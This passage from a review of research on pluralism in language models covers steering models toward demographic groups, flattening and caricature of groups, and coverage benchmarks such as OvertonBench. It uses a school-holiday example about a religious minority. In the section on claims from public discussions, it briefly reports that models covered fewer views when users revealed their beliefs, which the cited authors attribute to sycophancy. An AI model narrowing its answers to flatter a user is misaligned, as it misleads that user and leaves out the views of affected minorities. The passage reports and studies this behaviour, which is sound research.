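In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues steered models towards 22 groups, among them Republicans, Asian Americans and Jews, on 500 of OpinionQA's most contentious questions. For each question they kept whichever of the three prompts worked best, which favored the models. All but one model moved closer to the groups' views, but the gains were modest. They were also similar in size across groups, so steering closed none of the gaps between the groups a model matched well by default and those it matched badly.

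Labels help later models only slightly more consistently than earlier ones. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and an international survey about science and health. They compared prompts that named no group with prompts that included a group label, for instance by beginning "Imagine you are" a member of the group. When asked to state percentages, the strongest models from each of five families had an average alignment score of 0.811 with a label and 0.801 without one. When the researchers instead asked for single answers several times and pooled them, the average was 0.640 with or without a label. Labels raised some individual scores and lowered others. With reworded prompts on the World Values Survey, the label raised Claude 3.5's score from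 0.465 to 0.610 and lowered OLMo-2's from 0.753 to 0.583.

Lee and colleagues obtained somewhat better results from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, on five sets of survey questions. They also included a useful comparison that most studies leave out, a prompt that gives only the country. The figures are average total variation distances from the groups' real answers, so lower is better:

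| Survey | No description | Country only | One group trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| OpinionQA, round 26 | 0.189 | 0.173 | 0.178 |
| OpinionQA, round 29 | 0.171 | 0.139 | 0.130 |
| SocSci210, first subset | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.323 |
| SocSci210, second subset | 0.241 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Average | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.197 |

Naming a trait such as sex or age brought the model's answers closer to the group's on four of the five surveys, so Δ_g was usually positive. But "You are from USA" did almost exactly as well on average. Much of a group label's apparent success may therefore come from getting the model to answer as an American of any kind. A fairer test of whether a model can reproduce a group's opinions would compare the group's label with the country's, instead of with no description.

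### Steering with the group's own data

Real answers from the group help more reliably. Meister and colleagues found that adding five example distributions brought four of their five models closer to the groups than a label alone did; GPT-3.5 was the exception. The examples also reduced stereotyping. The researchers had asked 346 people how likely they were to read books from a list of 235. Models steered to Democrats by label alone portrayed them as keen readers, with a 25% chance of being "very likely" to read a given book and 13% of being "very unlikely", when the real figures were 12% and 33%. Adding example distributions narrowed the gap considerably.

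The data have to come from members of the group being represented. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, personas based on film reviews, shopping histories or other surveys rarely did better than a label naming a single trait. The researchers attribute this largely to wrong guesses about people's demographics, which put personas in the wrong groups. Alignment improved substantially when they used people's true demographics. Personas based on respondents' other answers to the same survey did best, and small, underrepresented groups gained the most. This is the most encouraging result here for minorities, but it depends on group members having already answered much of the survey.

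Fine-tuning might extend the benefit to groups with less data. Suh and colleagues report that training on SubPOP reduced the gap between models' and people's answers by up to 46% compared with earlier methods, and that the improvement carried over to surveys and groups outside the training data. But 46% is the best case, and the worst-served groups may have gained much less.

That concern is justified in Singapore, at least. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the answers of 2,012 people there to 214 questions from the World Values Survey. They grouped the respondents by one or two of sex, age, ethnicity and religion, which gave 98 groups large enough to analyze. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly predicted a group's most common answer 57.4% of the time.

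Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller open models on 50 of the groups and tested them on the other 48, which all combined traits that were never paired in the training data, such as age and religion. Accuracy on these new groups rose by an average of 17.4%. But models were already better at predicting the answers of young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans, and fine-tuning widened the disparities between groups on a measure that accounts for how wrong each answer was. The worst-served groups fell further behind the others, though their own results may have improved.

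As a simpler correction, Kambhatla and colleagues fitted a regression that converts a model's percentage for an answer into the percentage of people who would choose it. One to ten real distributions were often enough to fit it. The correction raised alignment scores by 16.3% on average, though the effect varied by region. Averaged over five models prompted without a label, alignment with Western Africa rose from 0.806 to 0.894, while alignment with Australia and New Zealand fell from 0.856 to 0.826.

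The prompt named no region, and the regression used only the model's percentages, so every region received the same corrected answers. These happened to suit some regions better than the original answers had, so the result does not show that the model learned about Western Africans. Over all three surveys, these corrected answers averaged 0.851 when the models stated percentages, and corrected answers with a group label averaged 0.862. A model can score about 0.85 with a range of groups without any information about which group it is supposed to represent.

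### Whether opinions fit together

A model might match a group on each question separately and still be wrong about which of the group's opinions go together. In real populations, support for one policy often goes with opposition to another. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* tests this by calculating how closely each pair of survey answers rose and fell together across ten groups, then comparing the pattern in the models' answers with the pattern in people's.

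When each question was considered separately, OpinionGPT matched the real answer distributions more closely than a persona-prompted model for eight of the ten groups. It was slightly worse at reproducing how answers to different questions were related, with a correlation of 0.090 between its pattern and the human one, compared with 0.158 for persona prompting. The patterns from two random halves of the human respondents had a correlation of 0.999, so both methods missed nearly all of the structure.

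The test covered one small model, Phi-3 Mini. Because it used group averages, it doesn't show whether a simulated group member would hold a believable set of opinions. It does show that improving a model's answers to single questions may not improve its picture of how opinions are related, such as whether the groups that favor school holidays also favor other kinds of accommodation.

### Flattening and caricature

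Flattening means portraying a group as more uniform than it is, or several groups as more alike than they are. Caricature means exaggerating how far a group differs from others. A model can do both at once. In the school-holiday example, a model that always gives each group's most common answer portrays everyone in the minority as answering "yes" and everyone in the majority as answering "no". This flattens both groups and increases the distance between them from 0.6 to 1. When two groups share a most common answer, the same behavior would make them look identical. That would happen often in Singapore, where all the groups in Tan and colleagues' study shared a most common answer on 49 of the 214 questions.

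Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured the differences between groups directly, using countries as the groups. For each question, they averaged the countries' answer distributions with equal weight. They then measured each country's distance from that average using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no answers. They averaged these distances over countries and questions, then divided the average for simulated people by the average for real people. A ratio below 100% means the simulation makes countries too similar, and one above 100% means it makes them too different.

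They tested four open models on six questions from the World Values Survey in six countries, and on a personality test in three, with 300 simulated people per country for each method. The last column gives the average divergence from each country's real answers for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the World Values Survey:

| How the prompt described the simulated people | Differences between countries, as a share of the real ones | Divergence from the real answers |
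|---|---|---|
| By country only | 184% to 501% | 0.247 |
| With one-line personas assigned to a country and then expanded | 44% to 99% | 0.123 |
| With personas built from a fixed list of traits | 14% to 59% | 0.085 |

Every model produced caricatures when given only the country's name. Personas built from a list of traits usually matched each country's answers most closely, but they also reduced the differences between countries more than any other method.

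The divergence behind these percentages grows roughly with the square of a difference. When the researchers shrank every real difference on the World Values Survey by a fifth, the measure fell to 62%. For Qwen3.5-27B on that survey, the trait-based personas scored 27%, which corresponds to differences about half their real size. The country-only prompt scored 439%, or about twice the real size.

This kind of flattening adds little to an ordinary distance measure. A simulation that removed all differences between countries but otherwise matched people perfectly would have diverged from the real answers only 9.3% as much as the typical model did on the World Values Survey, and 2.3% as much on the personality test. Models' other errors are so large that a method can erase most of the differences between groups and still have the best overall score.

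Some of the flattening may come from the method, because the researchers drew the personas' traits from the same list for every country. Their measure also doesn't capture the direction of differences between countries. If a model swapped Kenya's answers with Germany's, the result would still be 100%, so the measure is best used alongside the distance between the model's answers and each group's real answers. Countries aren't small groups, but the same calculation would work for religions or ethnic groups within a country.

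### Speaking as members do, or as outsiders imagine

Steered models can also write free-form text in a group's name, which multiple-choice tests don't measure. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that the usual way of training models leads them to misportray groups in such text and flatten the differences within each group.

The argument that models misportray groups starts from the fact that online text rarely identifies its author's race, sex or disability. When a text does name a group, an outsider may well have written it. A model told to speak as a member may therefore reproduce what outsiders write about the group.

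They attribute flattening to the training objective, which they say rewards models for favoring the likelier answer over rarer ones. This part of the argument is weaker, because the usual objective, cross-entropy, is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each continuation actually occurs, including rare ones. Instruction tuning is a more plausible cause, given how much it worsened collapse in Jang and colleagues' experiments.

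To test both claims, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities defined by race, sex or gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. The researchers also told four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of each identity. They collected 100 free-text answers per identity from each source and compared them on six measures of similarity, based on wording, meaning and a five-point coding of the answers.

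One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of these comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons for each identity, and the models were significantly closer to the imitations in 32 for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 15 for White people. In one example, GPT-4, answering about immigration as a person with impaired vision, wrote that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. The effect did not appear in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

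White people had the most consistent result on the first question, so a group evidently doesn't have to be small or marginalized to be misportrayed. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans seldom mention their own race, so text about being White often comes from other people. They argue that the harm is greater for groups that others have historically spoken for. For example, caretakers and relatives of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment when autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma.

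Some of the resemblance may also arise because the models and the outsiders were both playing a role, while the members were not. People playing a role may rely on their assigned identity, whether or not they know much about it. The researchers removed words that named the identity before comparing the answers, but a remark about not seeing the border would remain.

The evidence of flattening is more consistent. All four models gave less varied answers than people on every question and by nearly every measure. Across 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five coded categories. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, as though everyone in the group had the same experience, while one real participant described using both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, did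 not solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's on most measures. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to group members' own, but a gap remained.

These models are old, but Wang and colleagues expect the problems to last as long as developers train models in the same way. Their prediction doesn't cover models trained on data that links texts to their authors' identities. OpinionGPT's Reddit data roughly does this, and training on it produced more varied answers than persona prompting did. Those answers often varied more than the real groups' answers, so training on members' own words can also overstate their disagreements.

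### What accurate steering would leave unsolved

Even if future models overcame these problems and could give any group's exact distribution on request, a member of the religious minority would have to tell an assistant their religion or get the population's answers. That could be a serious problem for a marginalized community whose members have reasons to keep their identity private. Survey simulations avoid it because the researcher chooses the group. In an assistant, the best solution is probably to let people name an outlook instead of an identity, since someone can ask for the case for religious accommodation without saying what they believe. Having the assistant guess people's identities would be worse, because it would sometimes be wrong and people could no longer decide whether to disclose them. In Lee and colleagues' pilot test on one survey, a model's guesses about people's demographics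 were right 81% of the time when its confidence was high and 39% of the time otherwise.

Steering also leaves the model's default unchanged. A head teacher from the majority who asks about the holidays without naming a group would still get "yes" only 11.8% of the time, however accurately the model could give the minority's views when steered. That answer matters to members of the minority because she helps decide whether the school closes. But a developer who can steer a model accurately could also use the groups' distributions to build a different default, such as one that presents the views of the people most affected. The problem arises when a developer treats steering as a substitute for choosing a good default.

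Every group has minorities of its own. Suppose again that a third of the religious minority belongs to a denomination whose members all answer "yes". The other two thirds must then be split 0.55 / 0.375 / 0.075 for the minority as a whole to be at 0.70 / 0.25 / 0.05. Even a perfectly steered model is 0.30 from the denomination and 0.15 from the rest. The denomination is still much better off than under population weights, because a model that ignored it would be 0.15 from the minority's distribution but at most 0.01 from the national one. This defense works only if the target is the full distribution. If the target is the most common answer, as in Tan and colleagues' study, a perfect model always says "yes" and never gives the dissenters' answers.

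A developer could also steer a model to narrower groups, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that models can learn about combinations of traits absent from their training data. But each division leaves fewer respondents to check the model against, and even the narrowest group will always include people who disagree with the rest.

Members of a group also disagree with one another. If a model steered to the minority answers in proportion to the group's opinions, a member hears their own view about 56% of the time on average (0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05²), up from 21% with the population's distribution. The answer is still wrong for them 44% of the time. This doesn't matter to someone estimating how the group would vote, but an assistant would do better to ask people what they think. Wu and Bodhwani treat this kind of personalization as a separate aim, because a model can predict individuals well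 without representing a population's disagreements.

Treating a group as a stand-in for its members also encourages the idea that identity determines what people think and how they talk. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 began answers as a Black woman with phrases such as "Hey girl!" and answers as a White man with "Hey buddy". When they wanted only a wide range of responses, for instance to imagine how a new product might cause harm, personas without demographic traits worked at least as well, so there is little reason to mention identity in such cases.

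Finally, a model that gives people the views of their own group might leave them in an echo chamber. Santurkar and colleagues and Meister and colleagues both warn of this, but neither paper tested it. The effect would depend on whose views people ask for. The head teacher might learn something from the model, but only if she thought to ask for the minority's opinions instead of her own group's. People are often poor judges of what other groups think. When Meister and colleagues had crowd workers estimate the opinion distributions of US groups, the workers' average distance from the truth was 0.250, and GPT-4's was only slightly smaller, at 0.204.

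## Covering the full range of reasonable views

If an assistant set out every reasonable view on school holidays, the head teacher would read the minority's reasons without having to ask for them. Members of the minority would find their view in the answer without having to disclose their religion. Covering every reasonable view avoids these two problems with steering. It also avoids the main problem with population weighting, because each view counts once, however few people hold it.

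Someone still has to draw up the list of views, though, and most of the difficulties with coverage come from how they do it.

### Measuring coverage

To measure coverage, researchers collect people's views on a question, group equivalent ones, decide which views are reasonable, and check which of those appear in a model's response. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population and clustering the answers, for instance by meaning. They mention several ways to decide what is reasonable, including further polling, a minimum level of support and rules that the developer sets.

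Call the set of reasonable views that people hold O_H and the set of views in the model's response O_M. Wu and Bodhwani define two ratios:

Coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

Validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

Coverage is the share of people's views that the response includes, and validity is the share of the response's views that people actually hold.

The three answer options in the school-holiday survey hide people's reasons, so suppose that researchers also ask for those and find four views:

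| View | Share of majority | Share of minority | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't close: it disrupts everyone's schooling | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.4865 |
| Excuse pupils on request | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.3955 |
| Close: schools already close for the majority's holidays | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.103 |
| Close: having to ask for a day off exposes pupils to bullying | 0 | 0.50 | 0.015 |

Four possible responses would score as follows. The last column is a variant that weights each view by its share of the population.

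| Views in the response | Coverage | Validity | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't close" and "excuse pupils" | 0.50 | 1 | 0.882 |
| All except the bullying reason | 0.75 | 1 | 0.985 |
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four, plus two that nobody holds | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

Leaving out the bullying reason lowers coverage by 0.25, but if views are weighted by prevalence, it lowers coverage by only 0.015, even though half the minority holds that view. Weighting therefore protects the minority much less. It has the same problem as an overall distance, which small groups barely affect.

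Validity is necessary because a model could otherwise raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate. Wu and Bodhwani add that researchers have to remove paraphrases, or a response could get credit several times for the same view. Language models are unreliable at this. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test that combines structured debates from the website Kialo with discussions from Reddit, found that models overestimate how many viewpoints a set of opinions contains. An automated judge with this fault might count paraphrases of one view as separate views.

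### OvertonBench

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured coverage by asking people whether models' responses represented them. They recruited a sample of 1,208 people in the United States, representative by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Their test, OvertonBench, has 60 questions. Fifteen are political, on topics such as gun control and the death penalty, and 45 are about values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

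Each participant answered three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. Participants wrote a short statement of their view and then rated eight models' responses by how well each represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). They also voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

The researchers identified the distinct viewpoints in these votes by adapting a clustering method from Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. The method clusters people who vote alike, comparing any two people only on statements that both voted on. It splits off people who are far from every cluster and merges clusters that are very similar, so the number of viewpoints can differ between questions. The political questions averaged 9.6 clusters and the others 7.1.

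The clusters seem to reflect real differences of opinion. Participants agreed with 85% of the statements they voted on from their own cluster and 49% of those from other clusters. But 49% is still a lot of agreement, and a standard measure of how well clusters separate averaged 0.38, which the researchers describe as moderate. Some neighboring clusters may be variations on one view.

A cluster counts as represented if its members give the response an average rating of at least 4. A model's OvertonScore is the share of clusters it represents, averaged over the questions. The people who hold a view therefore judge whether a response represents it well, which guards against the outsiders' portrayals that Wang and colleagues found in steered models. A response that mentions a view only to dismiss it would probably get low ratings from the people who hold it.

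The table gives the scores after a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, along with three reference points:

| | OvertonScore | Weighted by prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.397 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 |
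| Gemma 3-27B | 0.350 | 0.429 |
| *Covering any one view per question* | 0.169 | – |
| *Covering only the largest view per question* | – | 0.524 |
| *Counting a view if any of the eight models covered it* | 0.687 | 0.768 |

Scores ranged from 0.35 to about 0.41, so a typical response represented well under half of the viewpoints. Most of the differences between models are too small to matter, and only Gemma's OvertonScore differed significantly from the average. Even pooled together, all eight responses left out 31% of the views. Models were also poor at representing common views. All except DeepSeek V3 had a lower weighted score than a hypothetical model that represented only the largest cluster on every question.

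The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini represented two of them, a call for stricter laws that about 61% of participants supported and a mixed position that about 5% supported. That gives a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, and a weighted coverage of 0.66. The other seven models represented none of the six.

No model scored highest on every set of questions. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest OvertonScore (0.358) and DeepSeek V3 the lowest (0.219). On the other questions, DeepSeek V3 had the highest (0.492) and o4-mini the second lowest (0.395).

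Covering more views may also make a model look less neutral. An earlier study asked people how politically slanted models' responses were. Across the seven models and 15 questions that the two studies shared, models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted. The correlation between coverage and the slant score was −0.41, with lower scores meaning a stronger lean towards Democrats. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views. Seven models are too few to establish the pattern, but the explanation is plausible and is a reason not to use perceived neutrality as a substitute for coverage.

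The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the political questions from their written statements and their ratings of other responses. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, hardly better than the 0.70 from averaging each participant's other ratings, but it ranked the models much as people had, with a correlation of 0.88. When the researchers used it to score three newer models, Grok-4 got 0.348, GPT-5.1 got 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.188, compared with 0.362 for o4-mini. These scores give no sign that coverage improves as models become more capable, though the three newer models date from 2025 and current ones might score differently.

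### Views with only one holder

OvertonScores depend heavily on very small clusters. Participants' views on the death penalty fell into nine clusters. DeepSeek R1's response represented four of them, for a coverage of 0.44, but none of the five that contained 93% of participants, so its weighted coverage was only 0.066. With about 60 participants, a share of 0.066 is four people, so each of the four represented views belonged to one person.

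One person's view can count as much as a view that 30 people share. That may seem good for minority opinions, but one rating is weak evidence that a response represents a viewpoint, and small clusters reach the required average more easily by chance. Suppose that half the people who hold a view would rate a response 5 and the other half 2, for an average of 3.5. A cluster with one member would count as represented half the time, and a cluster of 40 about 2% of the time. This may partly explain why models so often missed the largest view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people who share a viewpoint don't always agree on whether a response represents it.

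Larger clusters did give slightly higher average ratings (the correlation was 0.25), so the models mildly favored common views. The same three models came out on top at every lower cut-off tested, down to an average of 3.6, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

A sample of 60 can also miss a view completely. If the school-holiday question were part of the test, the sample would include fewer than two people from the minority on average, and there would be a 40% chance that nobody in it held the bullying reason. A response that left that reason out could then still have perfect coverage, because counting each view once protects only the views that have been collected.

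### Claims from public discussions

Researchers can avoid relying on a small panel by collecting views from existing discussions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) does this with PluralEval, an evaluation method, and WildSCOPE, a dataset of people's free-form responses to questions in several domains. PluralEval breaks the responses into non-overlapping claims and checks how many a model's answer includes. A claim is a smaller unit than a viewpoint, so this method could show that an answer included the minority's conclusion but not its reason.

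It has weaknesses that OvertonBench lacks. Language models judge whether a response contains a claim, and the people who made the claims don't get to say whether the response represents them. People who join public discussions are not a random sample of the population, and members of a marginalized community may have good reasons not to take part.

Mundada and colleagues found that models covered fewer views when the user revealed their own belief. They attribute this to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Coverage then shrinks in the situation where it would help the minority most. If the head teacher mentions that she is against closing the school, the assistant may leave out the reasons that could change her mind. A test made up of neutral questions, such as OvertonBench, will not detect this.

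### How training affects coverage

RLHF and instruction tuning often make a model give the same answer almost every time it has to choose a single option, but longer responses may differ. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that the same training moves models away from matching the distribution of opinions and towards covering the range of reasonable views.

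They put 434 contentious yes-or-no questions, five times each, to versions of Llama 2 with and without this training. GPT-4 classified each response as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The untrained model mostly gave one side, which varied between attempts. The trained model usually presented both sides, was much more consistent, and gave responses about eleven times as long. Lake and colleagues conclude that the trained model mostly combined the useful information from several of the untrained model's responses into one, and left out what was irrelevant or unhelpful.

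This qualifies the evidence of collapse, since a model that always gives the same response may still include several views in it. The evidence is weaker for minorities. With only two sides to cover, a response can count as "both" while omitting most of the reasons on each. In the school-holiday example, a response that gave only the case against closing and the equal-treatment case for it would qualify, even though it left out the minority's most common reason. GPT-4 also judged which lost content was helpful, and it may have undervalued unusual opinions. The low scores in OvertonBench suggest that this kind of training doesn't bring models very close to full coverage.

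Developers can also train for coverage directly. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, reward a model for each response according to three things:

- **Coverage**, the share of a list of reference views that the response matches. Each view in the response can match only one reference view, so repeating a popular view in different words earns nothing extra.
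- **Uniqueness**, the share of the response's views that are distinct from one another.
- **Format**, a smaller reward for laying the views out in a standard way.

The gains on their own test were large. They scored responses with natural language inference, a technique for judging whether one text implies another. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, averaged 16.6 with an ordinary prompt, 27.2 with a prompt that asked for multiple perspectives, and 46.7 after training. On one measure of accuracy, the trained model scored 37.4% higher than an OpenAI model with about seven times as many parameters.

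But the reward contains no term for validity. If a model adds a distinct view that nobody holds, its coverage score stays the same and its uniqueness score does not fall. The reference views also reflect real opinions only indirectly. They come from a dataset of perspectives that a model wrote and people then reviewed, and Fu and colleagues had a language model add more where a situation had fewer than five. Reviewers can reject a bad perspective but are less likely to notice a missing one. If no model generated the bullying reason, training would not reward including it. Fu and colleagues do report that the method also works well on OvertonBench, where the views come from people.

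Sorensen and colleagues' definition also allows sampling many responses from a model and counting the views across all of them. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, show how this can fall short. They gave five open models creative tasks, such as thinking of uses for a rope, and measured what share of people's responses had a close counterpart among the models' responses. On the uses task, the average share was 0.352, compared with 0.889 for an equally large sample of other people's responses. The gap was largest for the most unusual human responses.

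When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 to make the output more random, average coverage on the uses task rose from 0.208 to 0.495. The share of responses that resembled anything a person had written, which is close to a measure of validity, fell modestly from 0.971 to 0.917. Listing uses for a rope differs from expressing political opinions, but if the pattern carries over, models are most likely to miss the views that coverage is meant to protect.

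### Who decides what is reasonable

Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, a view without suggestive evidence counts as reasonable only if "significant swaths of the population" agree with it. Half the minority supports the bullying reason and nobody else does. That is 0.5 × 0.03 = 1.5% of the population, which is hard to call a significant swath. Any threshold above 3% would exclude every view that only members of the minority hold, even one that all of them hold.

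A threshold can even penalize a response for including a rare view. With a minimum of 5%, only three of the four views on school holidays count as reasonable. A response that omits the bullying reason then has perfect coverage, while one that includes all four views has a validity of 0.75. Group size affects the measure again when someone decides which views to list, and it does more damage there than in a weighted average, which still gives a small weight to a view held by few people.

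The same threshold would include a prejudice against the minority if a third of the majority held it. Developers could remove the prejudice on safety grounds, but the bullying reason would still be excluded.

The evidence test is more promising, because it doesn't depend on how many people agree. If a study had found that pupils who ask for religious holidays off suffer more bullying, the view would qualify however few people held it. But researchers may never have studied the experiences of a small group. Such evidence also can't settle questions of value, such as whether a state that closes schools for one religion's holidays owes the same to another.

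The choice of judges also matters. If a developer asked 20 randomly chosen people which views were reasonable, there would be a 54% chance that none of them belonged to the minority. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that datasets record who proposed each view, who validated it, and where they disagreed about what is relevant or defensible. They also recommend looking for views missing from common model outputs and checking automated judges against people, especially on perspectives that may be unfamiliar to the automated judges.

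Small groups can be excluded even earlier, when someone decides whether a question has a single correct answer. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if the overwhelming majority of people "across various backgrounds" would agree with it, and they intend assistants to cover the range of reasonable views on questions that have no single correct answer. Suppose that 97% of a country agrees on something and the other 3% all belong to one religion. Whether the assistant should mention the minority's view then depends on how strictly the developer applies "across various backgrounds".

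One remedy is to apply the threshold within each group. The bullying reason has 50% support within the minority, so it would pass any ordinary threshold. But group boundaries would then matter again, as they did for equal weights. People who share a fringe belief could describe themselves as a group and claim 100% support for it. Developers would need to define groups by something other than the opinion in question, such as religion or region, and even then some unpopular and harmful views would pass. That risk is probably acceptable on a question like school holidays, where the people most affected are a small group, but it would be harder to justify on a question about vaccines.

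### False balance

If a response gives each of the four views a paragraph, a view that 1.5% of people hold gets a quarter of the space, and readers could easily conclude that opinion is evenly divided. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly defined set of reasonable answers can lead to such false balance, and suggest that the model state how much support or certainty each view has.

Whether a reader needs to know how many people hold a view or how strong the evidence for it is depends on the view. Whether asking for a day off leads to bullying is a factual question, so the strength of the evidence matters more than how many people believe it. A response that gave only popularity figures would make the bullying reason look weak even if it were well established. Whether a school should treat religions equally is a question of value, so a reader who wants to know where the public stands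 needs the level of support.

The figures would also have to be accurate. Sorensen and colleagues noted in 2024 that language models struggled to convey certainty or support. In Meister and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 was most accurate when it stated percentages, but even then its errors were many times larger than the 1.5% in question. An assistant would do better to quote a survey, if one exists, than to estimate. In this respect coverage depends on distribution matching, because the model needs a good estimate of the opinion distribution to describe the views honestly.

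Even an accurate figure can mislead. "1.5% of the population" and "half of the religious minority" describe the same people, but the first makes their view sound eccentric and the second makes it sound like a community's concern. On a question that affects one group far more than others, the best response would probably include both figures.

### Reserving space for groups in a list

Social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one collective result, offers a more exact way to decide which views deserve a place. Fish and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, start with n people and a list of k statements meant to represent them. Each person has a utility for every statement, which measures how well it represents their view. The list satisfies *balanced justified representation* if someone can match each person to one statement on it so that two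 conditions hold:

1. Each statement has the same number of people, n/k, rounded up or down.
2. There is no overlooked coalition. An overlooked coalition is a set of at least n/k people for whom some possible statement would have a utility of at least θ, while every one of them has a statement with a utility below θ.

Under this rule, a cohesive group earns a statement in a list of k statements once it makes up 1/k of the population. With 1,000 people and ten statements, a group needs 100 members. The minority has 30, so it can't claim a statement by itself. It could with a list of at least 34 statements, because the threshold would then fall below 30 people.

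That assumes all 30 agree on a statement. Only 21 of them want schools to close, and they would need a list of 48. The 15 who give the bullying reason would need a list of 67.

People can also form a coalition across group lines. Of the 1,000 people in the population, 118 want schools to close, 97 of them from the majority. That is enough people to claim one statement on a list of ten. The statement would have to be one they all like, such as "schools should close on these holidays", and could easily leave out the bullying reason. Allowing such coalitions still has an advantage over equal weights, because nobody has to list the groups in advance. Any people who share an opinion count as a coalition, so splitting a religion into denominations doesn't change the result.

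The guarantee prevents a coalition of n/k or more people from being overlooked, but fewer people than that can still be left without a good statement. With a list of 34 statements, n/k is about 29.4, so 29 of the minority's 30 members could be left without one. With 100 statements, at most nine could. The list must therefore be well over the minimum length to guarantee that most members of a small group are represented.

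Matching equal numbers of people to each statement also guards against false balance. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) considers a list with one statement for a proposal and one against. A version of the rule without the balance condition can allow this list, which gives both sides the same space, even when one opinion is much more popular than the other. The balance condition makes the space for each opinion reflect the share of people who hold it. In the school-holiday example, a list of ten would have about five statements against closing, four for excusing pupils and one for closing.

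Balanced justified representation is therefore a compromise between coverage and proportional weighting. It entitles a group to be represented on a list of k statements only if the group meets an explicit size threshold of 1/k. This suits a citizens' assembly that can publish a long report, but it suits an assistant much less well, because a response with five statements would have a threshold of 20%.

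Fish and colleagues also put the method into practice, using GPT-4 to write new statements and predict how much each participant would like them. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reports that 84% of participants later said their assigned statement captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". That is a good result overall, but it could occur even if every member of a 3% group were among the other 16%.

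### Coverage within groups

To find out whether small groups are missing from models' responses, researchers would have to measure coverage separately for each group. Wu and Bodhwani looked for studies that had done so and found none that met their criteria. They identified 70 works on pluralism in language models and related topics, of which 29 stated both a target and a real human population to compare the model with. Some of these addressed more than one combination of target and population, which gave 38 entries in all:

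| Target | Whole population | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerability | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distribution matching | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The four coverage studies include OvertonBench, PluralEval and the work of Fu and colleagues. Wu and Bodhwani caution that the empty cells reflect their search and criteria, and that someone may have studied the question elsewhere. Still, the gap in the evidence is serious, because the main argument for coverage is that it protects views few people hold, and these studies don't show whether models cover the views of small or marginalized groups as well as they cover everyone else's.

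Poole-Dayan and colleagues did compare how well their automated judge predicted ratings for participants of different sexes, ethnicities and parties, and found only a small difference by party. But a judge could be equally accurate for every group even if the model represented some groups much worse than others.

The school-holiday example shows what comparing coverage by group could reveal. Suppose a view belongs to a group's set if at least 5% of the group's members hold it. The majority's set then has three views and the minority's has four. A response that leaves out only the bullying reason covers all of the majority's views and three of the minority's four. Weighted by prevalence within each group, its coverage is 1 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority, compared with 0.985 for the whole population.

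Wu and Bodhwani propose a test along these lines. Researchers would ask large enough samples of several groups for their views on the same contested question, then ask every group which of the collected views it considers relevant or defensible. The answers would show which views have support across groups and which have it mainly within one. A model would get no credit for a stereotype associated with a group unless members of that group supported the view themselves.

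The test would also raise the question of how a response should attribute views. If the response gives the bullying reason without saying who holds it, the head teacher may not realize that the concern is common among the affected families, but calling it the minority's opinion leaves out the half of the minority who don't share it.

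## How well surveys measure small groups

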